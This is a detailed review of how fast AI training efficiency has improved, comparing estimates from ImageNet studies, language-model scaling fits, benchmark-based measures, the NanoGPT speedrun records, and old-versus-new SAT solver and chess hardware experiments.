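In image recognition, the computing needed to train a network to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year from 2012 to 2019. For language models, the best-known estimate is a factor of about 3 a year up to 2023, and estimates that include newer models range from 6 to 60 a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers held different things fixed and partly because the data are limited. One unresolved criticism could reduce the estimate for language models to about 1.1 a year, slower than Moore's law.

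### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less computing

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing it took to train neural networks to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern wave of interest in the field. They trained AlexNet and later networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, until each one put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the number of operations per photograph by the number of photographs and the number of passes through the whole set.

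By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. Moore's law would have delivered a factor of 11 over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time of efficiency at 16 months, and any doubling time converts into a yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the computing needed to train a network halves every 16 months, it falls by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68, each year. A result that took 100 GPU-hours one year would then take about 60 the next on the same machines.

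| Most efficient network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 | 1.8 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much work per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes. The median of the five steps is a factor of 1.9. A jump would have to reach 1.9³, or about 7, and none of the steps does.

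Small choices in the experiment can change the measured gain as much as a year or two of progress. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that shrinks the newer networks' training steps, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly changed the final accuracy.

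The choice of accuracy target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the computing needed to reach 60% accuracy, counting only first guesses, halved every 7.7 months. For 84% accuracy it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.7 months. Old networks can reach an easy target with more computing alone, but they might need practically unlimited computing to reach a demanding one, so almost all of the improvement at demanding targets is attributed to better methods.

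### Fitting one formula to many models

Statistical fits avoid choosing a single target. For language, Ho and colleagues (2024) used the scaling law described earlier, with better methods multiplying a model's size and data:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and Y the number of years since a reference date. The preferred version leaves out the loss that no model could avoid, because it could not be estimated well. If b is 0.7, a model published a year later performs as though it had been trained on about twice as much text (e^0.7 ≈ 2). The fit can only estimate b indirectly, by dividing how much the loss falls with each year by how much it falls with more text. The same procedure gives a for the parameters.

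Using a similar formula, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), a factor of 2.5 a year. To estimate how much each factor contributed to progress, they replaced an old network's date, data and compute with a newer network's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the improvement from each replacement. Algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks, and compute for 30% to 55%. Algorithms contributed the largest share in the early years.

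Ho and colleagues found that, for language models published between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this range as 2 to 6. Because the uncertainty compounds, the interval implies a total gain over nine years of anywhere from about 190-fold to about 17 million-fold.

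Their central estimate for 2014 to 2023 is a 22,000-fold gain, in a period when the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. But they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They caution that the results are not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones if developers applied every modern method.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

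Old collections of text are a poor test of what people now want from language models, and most benchmarks of more useful skills become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve on either side. They then related capability C to training compute F:

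C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the value of extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three families of Llama, Meta's openly released models, chosen because models within a family share one training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the computing needed for training fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

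This result depends heavily on k. The values of k from the first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4, while the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why extra computing seemed to be worth less in Llama 3.1. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9.

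*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates a much faster fall of 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Scher, used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that set new lows for the training compute used to reach it. The median slope was a 16-fold fall a year, and an average using weights he chose was 57-fold. Slopes for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. He also checked the result on two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, or roughly a 40-fold fall a year.

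The two studies measure different things. Scher measured how quickly other developers can reach a capability with less computing once one developer has reached it. These later developers know that the capability is attainable, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could identify them, because the computing spent on the larger model is missing from the smaller one's total. Their estimate is closer to what a leading developer would gain from better methods with a fixed amount of computing.

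*The Closing Window* (2026) quotes the whole range of 3 to 60 a year when discussing rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute. The catching-up rate matters more for such rules, because it determines how soon developers could reach a dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold.

A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models widely thought to have used far more computing than they needed. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and newer models use extra computing while answering, which the training totals leave out. Their forecasts for the following year were still fairly close, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and the commenter's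 forecast implying a 13-fold one.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by a co-author of the 2024 language study, gives a best guess that the computing needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all the computing used in training, including stages after the main run. The last column of the table covers one year of progress and assumes that hardware doubles every two years.

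| Estimate | What stays fixed | Models from | Yearly factor | Hardware-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability on 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6 | 5.2 |
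| Epoch AI | Capability in general | recent years | 10 | 6.6 |
| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 | 8.0 to 11.7 |

### Do the estimates give methods too much credit?

Larger models have usually also been newer and used newer methods, so it is hard to tell from published results how much each factor contributed. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and that laboratories consider the quality of their methods when deciding how much data and computing to use. The formula in the 2024 study instead assumes that all models from the same date use equally good methods.

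The resulting bias can go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods allow a laboratory to lead with less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and data use was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

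One comparison suggests that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping methods fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas the fit to published models gives about 0.04. If a year of progress lowers the loss by 4%, matching that reduction with more text would take 12% more at a β of 0.37, but 2.8 times as much at 0.04. The smaller exponent therefore implies a much larger gain in efficiency from the same observed improvement. Because the two values differ by a factor of nine, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the growth rate is overstated ninefold. Applied to the whole result, this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

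Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The Epoch AI review calls the objection "potentially quite devastating" but notes that other approaches also find fast progress. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which implies a gain of a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The Llama-based estimate also avoids part of the problem because it measures the value of computing among models trained with the same methods, but it relies on only twelve models. Whitfill's own estimate with Snodin and Becker, also listed in the review, is a factor of 3 a year.

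*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar estimates of how fast the computing needed has fallen. The 2024 study found that it halved every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of 4 a year, and *The Price of Progress* derives a factor of 3 a year from falling prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the one based on prices concerns the cost of running models, not training them. Even so, a true rate as low as a factor of 1.1 a year seems unlikely, given how much better recent models perform with the same training compute.

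Even a correct rate would not measure algorithms alone. The 2024 study cannot separate improvements in how models use text from improvements in the text itself, and according to the Epoch AI review, most of the gains probably came from data. The review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At a factor of 10 a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. Filtered text, text written by other models and distillation could explain part of that improvement, as could a few innovations that save more compute at larger scales. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train BERT itself.

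Training after the main run is even harder to assess. The review estimates that teaching models to reason before they answer improved results on some benchmarks as much as using roughly ten times the compute would have. But developers publish so little about this stage that nobody has a reliable trend. Scher believes this stage took less than 10% as much computing as the main run for most models in his data, with Grok 4 among the exceptions. Secrecy about the main run also distorts the record. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less computing, but Scher had no good compute estimate for o1. He therefore used Grok 3 as the starting point for that level, which may have made the later fall in computing look steeper than it was.

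### Methods, chips and spending

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe the effective compute of leading models after t years as

C = C₀ × (g_a × g_h × g_i)^t

The three yearly factors represent progress in algorithms and data (g_a), computing per dollar (g_h) and the extra compute developers get by spending more (g_i). Epoch AI's growth rates, given earlier, imply that g_h is 1.49 and g_i is about 3.4. If g_a is 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms and data then contribute about 40% of the growth, higher spending 45% and computing per dollar 15%. If g_a is 10, the share from algorithms and data rises to almost 60%. With a constant budget and a g_a of 3, a developer's effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and algorithms and data would contribute nearly three-quarters of that growth on the same scale.

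Methods played a smaller part in the early years of deep learning. Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute for the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. More computing contributed a factor of 300,000 and better methods a factor of 25, so methods account for about a fifth of the doublings. In the 2024 language study, methods account for about 42% of the doublings between 2014 and 2023. When Ho and colleagues instead compared pairs of models, they credited algorithms with 5% to 40% of the improvement in performance. On most estimates, methods have improved faster than chips, but for much of this period developers gained more by buying additional computing.

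### Why a smooth rate cannot reveal jumps

Steady progress and sudden jumps can produce the same average rate. Improving by a factor of 2.7 a year for nine years gives a total gain of about 7,600, and three sudden 20-fold gains separated by years of standstill would give about the same. The fits for vision and language assume a constant rate, so they cannot show which pattern occurred. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that they had too few networks, especially from the early years, to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant.

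Ho and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pace of progress had changed by letting the halving time differ before and after a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but splitting the period at other years made little difference, and the test could easily have missed weaker effects. They were also testing for a lasting change in the rate, while a jump is a single gain that may not change the later rate.

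The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues (2025) has a similar limitation. They found that the most capable models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35, but that figure includes the effect of more computing. The same procedure also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Comparing individual models gives finer detail but can suggest jumps that never happened. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less training compute. Scher points out that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release, which Epoch AI converts into an absurd 5¹²-fold, or 244-million-fold, improvement a year. Such gaps largely reflect differences between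 laboratories, and a developer may have had its better methods for months before releasing a model that used them. Researchers have to test innovations one at a time to find real jumps.

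## Did training gains come from a few large innovations or many small ones?

For language models, the answer depends on how much compute the developer uses. In small training runs, most innovations make training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together give less than a hundredfold gain. In runs as large as those of 2023, one innovation, the Transformer architecture, probably accounts for most of the progress since 2012, though this finding relies on a long extrapolation. Both findings come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A public contest to train one small model as fast as possible provides a separate record of improvements and their dates.

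### What single changes are worth

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
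| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal codes for word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than their separate gains predict. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, rescaling method, position code and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the step from the older LSTM architecture, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. An old part may reduce efficiency more in a modern network than it did among the old parts it was designed to work with. The size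 of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older of the two designs, reads a text one token at a time. Its memory is a fixed-length list of numbers, and at each token it calculates how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. To predict "are" in "The keys that the guard left on the table are missing", the network has to keep the plural subject in memory through the seven words after "keys".

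A Transformer, the design that replaced it after 2017, stores separate information for every earlier token. At each position, it scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the stored information. If three earlier tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79, and the others get about 0.11 each. This gives the network direct access to "keys", however far back the word is.

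To see how the two designs respond to extra compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted a curve to the excess loss, which is the loss above the level that no model could avoid:

excess loss = A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but halving the excess loss would take about 1,700 times as much compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. If an LSTM needs G times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with C, then

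A_LSTM ÷ (G × C)^0.067 = A_Transformer ÷ C^0.093

and solving for G gives

G = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = k × C^0.39

where k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. With equal exponents, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. The retro Transformer came close to this, with an exponent of 0.089. An innovation whose gain changes with compute, as the Transformer's does, is called scale-dependent.

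In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at an excess loss of 3.4 to a factor of 29 at an excess loss of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. They compare it with an estimate of 20 to 50 by Sanderson and colleagues (2025), for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and with the 60 they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But the March 2024 version of Ho and colleagues' study gives a median of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. By that estimate, the gain from the Transformer equaled nearly two years of ordinary progress, or about 20% of the total gain over nine years.

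### The same compute, divided differently

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that size and text should grow about equally. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Later studies traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, a parameter count that left some out, and an unsuitable training schedule.

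For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these two plans:

| Rule | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 6 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

With the Chinchilla rule, a developer could reach the Kaplan model's loss using 3.7 times less compute. This gain also grows with scale. The same formulas give a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴, because Kaplan's rule leaves large models increasingly short of training text. The estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

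### Which innovations count as jumps?

Gundlach and colleagues combined their results to estimate the total gain since the LSTM for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute they use for 2023.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of total gain (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
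| **Total** | **3,360** | **100%** |

Most of the 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test these models but took a factor of 2 from other studies. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues found. The difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, untested innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

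On these figures, the Transformer is a jump and Chinchilla is a borderline case. The median gain across the nine innovations (six component changes, mixture of experts, Chinchilla and the Transformer) is 1.67, so a jump has to reach 1.67³, or about 4.7. Chinchilla's gain of 3.7 at 2023 scale falls short, but at 10²³ FLOP it would be about 7, which is enough. Chinchilla and mixture of experts both pass at 2023 scale if the gains from the six component changes are reduced to match those changes' combined effect, because the median then falls to about 1.1.

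The Transformer was introduced in 2017, and its advantage over the older LSTM design grew as developers used more training compute. Developers of notable models increased that compute about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this alone would raise the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer over LSTMs by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models would keep a constant twofold advantage and show no progress. A smooth fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance could therefore come from a single large invention whose advantage grew as training compute increased.

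Developers with little compute benefited far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, while Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over ten years.

### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 estimate is for a run about 64,000 times larger, so a small error in the exponents changes the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In each case the Transformer and Chinchilla together made up most of the total, so the evidence that a few innovations dominate is stronger than the evidence for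 any particular estimate of the total gain.

The LSTM might also have done better with a different setup. It had one layer, and its training could link words only within stretches of 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that using two layers made it worse, while removing dropout, a safeguard against overfitting, helped. But they left out later LSTM variants and found very few earlier studies of how to scale LSTMs up. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap with the Transformer or change the exponents. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small gap with the right settings.

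Evidence from other studies is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech, but Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the scaling exponent changed little between designs. Sanderson and colleagues suggested that large architectural changes might be scale-dependent, and Gundlach and colleagues appear to be the first to test this directly for the Transformer in language modelling.

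The experiments also kept the training text the same, which excludes what may be the largest source of gains. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in the main training run comes mostly from data. Gundlach's view in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is more qualified. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 needed about a tenth as much text as the original may have used, but much of that saving probably came from not repeating the same text many times. Gundlach suspects that better text alone saved a factor of 2 to 4.

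### Two years of speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The hardware, text and target stay the same, so almost all of the improvement comes from methods and code. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) contains the rules and a dated history.

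The table shows the starting point, every record up to October 2025 that was at least 10% faster than the one before, and some later records for comparison. The March 2026 time is from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the May time is from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Speedup over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | Starting program | 45 | – |
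| 2 | June 2024 | Learning rate, rotary position codes | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 11 October 2024 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | Four changes to the network | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 18 October 2024 | Muon's work divided among the GPUs | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 3 November 2024 | Separate input and output word tables | 10.8 | 1.11 |
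| 9 | 6 November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, and two other changes | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | FlexAttention | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 15 | 8 December 2024 | New connection pattern, faster code | 3.95 | 1.12 |
| 29 | 3 September 2025 | FlashAttention 3 | 2.73 | 1.03 |
| 41 | 24 October 2025 | NorMuon optimiser | 2.35 | 1.01 |
| 77 | March 2026 | – | 1.43 | – |
| – | May 2026 | Adjustable correction to attention | 1.35 | 1.01 |

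Of the 40 steps up to record 41, five were speedups of more than 25%, four of 10% to 25%, 16 of 2% to 10%, and 15 of less than 2%. (Record 22 is compared with a new timing of record 21 because the rules and software had changed.) The median speedup is 3.4%, which puts the threshold for a jump at about 10.5%. Nine records exceed it, all set by December 2024, and together they account for 70% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. The 36 records from October 2025 to March 2026 averaged 1.4% each. Including them would lower the median and therefore the threshold, so some smaller early steps might also count as jumps.

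Splitting the series in two would also change the count. Among the first 20 steps alone, the median is 8.7% and only four steps pass; Muon, the contest's best-known invention, narrowly misses. Among the next 20, a step of 3% is enough to pass, and two do.

Muon's effect was also larger than its first record suggests. An optimiser turns the errors in each training step into changes to the parameters. Muon prevents a few directions of change from dominating by repeatedly replacing the strength s of each direction with

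3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Muon evens out the strengths of the different directions in each weight update over five rounds. A direction that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.71, and most others end between about 0.7 and 1.1. Muon at first made training 1.26 times as fast, and improvements to it over the next two weeks, in records 4 and 6, raised the total speedup to 1.63 times. Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

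Many records combine several changes, which can make progress look more sudden than it was. Record 5 combined four changes, worth about 10% each if they contributed equally. In the contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, the second record cut the training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, mainly by adopting improvements from 19 records in the track for a smaller model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* separates the progress between July and October 2025 into 16 small improvements, which saved roughly 0.5 to 4 seconds each, with a median of 1.5 seconds.

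METR calculates that the 77 records made training 31 times as fast in 22 months. That equals about eight years of improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, but part of the gain was catching up, because the starting program reproduced a model from 2019 and entrants could improve it quickly with ideas published since then. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. A METR employee sorted the records with help from an AI model, so the division is approximate. Most of the early jumps came from adopting existing ideas, as did the jump in CPLEX 6.5.

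The contest favours ideas that help within a very short run. In 2026, djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen changes and gained 0.6 seconds. Several optimisers failed because they rely on averages that need more than the run's roughly 1,500 steps to settle. Some of these might help in a longer run, where some of the winning tricks might not. The evidence that gains transfer is fairly good so far, since the second track had achieved a 12-fold gain by the date the first reached 15-fold. In an earlier test, the contest's methods made a model of 1.5 billion parameters 2.5 times cheaper to train, at a time when they had made the small one 3.4 times faster to train.

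Gundlach also used the speedrun to check the 2025 experiments. The speedrun results imply that methods improved 6.8-fold between 2019 and 2023, but the experiments predict only a 2.9-fold improvement. He suspects that contestants tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark and that the experiments missed some innovations.

### Speedups found by AI systems

AI systems have begun to find training speedups, but so far only small ones. By April 2026 the contest's official history listed four records set by AI agents working with people. One of them, from Hiverge, made training 1.2% faster. METR judged that none of the four was a deep idea, but that they looked much like recent human records. An agent called Station also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, an error that people had missed for months. The teams did not disclose how much compute their agents used, and METR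 could not tell how closely people had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed.

Contestants must submit enough runs to show statistically that their method reaches the target loss, unless they only made the code more efficient. Records 22 to 25 had that exemption and probably missed the target by 0.001, but the organisers let them stand because they thought one of their own earlier changes had caused the miss.

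In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported on agents that had worked on a related contest to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. The company published its logs, so other researchers can examine the result.

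Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. The company claims to have beaten the main speedrun record of 79.7 seconds. Wang (2026) reports a new time of 77.34 seconds, and BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports 77.5. Either time would be about a 3% gain, roughly the threshold for a jump among records 22 to 41. A system that runs many lines of research at once may combine several small improvements in one record, as human contestants often did in 2024.

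New records are hard to attribute to an AI system alone, because its training data may include earlier solutions or the papers behind them. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) instead tests whether agents can reproduce known improvements. Each of its 19 tasks gives the agent the previous record's program, with or without hints about the next record. This lets researchers compare agents on steps of known size, although reproducing an improvement from a hint is easier than discovering it.

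## What happens when old programs run on new machines and new programs on old ones?

New SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 solve slightly more problems than old solvers on a computer from 2019. New solvers on the new computer solve far more than those two results would suggest, so the progress can't be split into fixed shares for algorithms and hardware. In chess, the split depends on the level of play used for the comparison.

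### The Time Leap Challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one had 3 GHz Xeon processors. Each solver attempted 200 instances with a limit of 900 seconds. The researchers capped memory at 512 MB on both machines because Intel computers from around 2002 rarely had more.

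| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| Chaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

On average, the new machine alone added 27 instances and the new solvers alone added 41, but changing both added 138, about twice their sum. Hardware's share of the credit therefore depends on which change is counted first. It is 20% (27 of the 138 instances) if the new machine comes first and 70% (97 instances) if the new solvers do. Averaging over both orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu did in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, would give hardware 45% and methods 55%, but that average is only a rule for dividing up the extra gain from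 combining the two.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider also pooled the results of each group, counting an instance as solved if at least one of the group's three solvers finished it. The old solvers on the old machine solved 87 instances. Switching to either the new machine or the new solvers raised the total to 124, a gain of 37, and switching to both raised it to 198, a gain of 111.

Some of the extra gain could come from counting solved instances instead of measuring speed. Suppose an old solver on an old machine would take 50 times the time limit to solve an instance. If better hardware and better methods each give a tenfold speedup, the solver would still take five times the limit with either one alone, but only half the limit with both. A benchmark with many such instances would show a large joint gain even though the two speedups simply multiply.

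The results for individual solvers are harder to explain this way. Siege solved 56 more instances on the new machine than on the old one, while GRASP solved only three more. MapleSAT, which had won the 2019 competition, solved the most instances on the new machine, with 195 against 178 for the 2008 version of MiniSat. On the old machine, it solved 77 and MiniSat solved 84. The choice of computer can therefore determine whether SAT solvers appear to have improved between 2008 and 2019. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider had no good explanation for MapleSAT's poor result on the old machine, but they suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

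Donald Knuth's solvers allow a cleaner comparison, because he programmed several generations of methods in the same style, without tricks for particular hardware. His backtracking solver finished 6 instances on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. In these tests, preprocessing appeared useless on the old machine, from 1999, but helped both solvers on the new one. On the old machine, it made no difference to the clause-learning solver and lowered the backtracking solver's total from 6 to 4. On the new machine, it added 6 instances to the clause-learning solver's total and raised the backtracking solver's from 4 to 45.

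Other instances might have given a different balance. Developers had widely used this set for tuning, which may have helped the new solvers. But many recent competition instances were too large for the old machine, and leaving them out probably made the new machine look less valuable. The test also covered only single-core solvers. Because it compares two generations about twenty years apart, it cannot show whether the gains came suddenly. The SAT Museum's year-by-year record is better evidence on that question.

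### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, used 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated the slowest computer on which Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could play at Kasparov's level. He had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs, varied the number of positions it could examine, and matched those numbers to the speeds of past processors rather than running it on them. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second, close to the 70 million or so that a 486 processor from 1994 could carry out.

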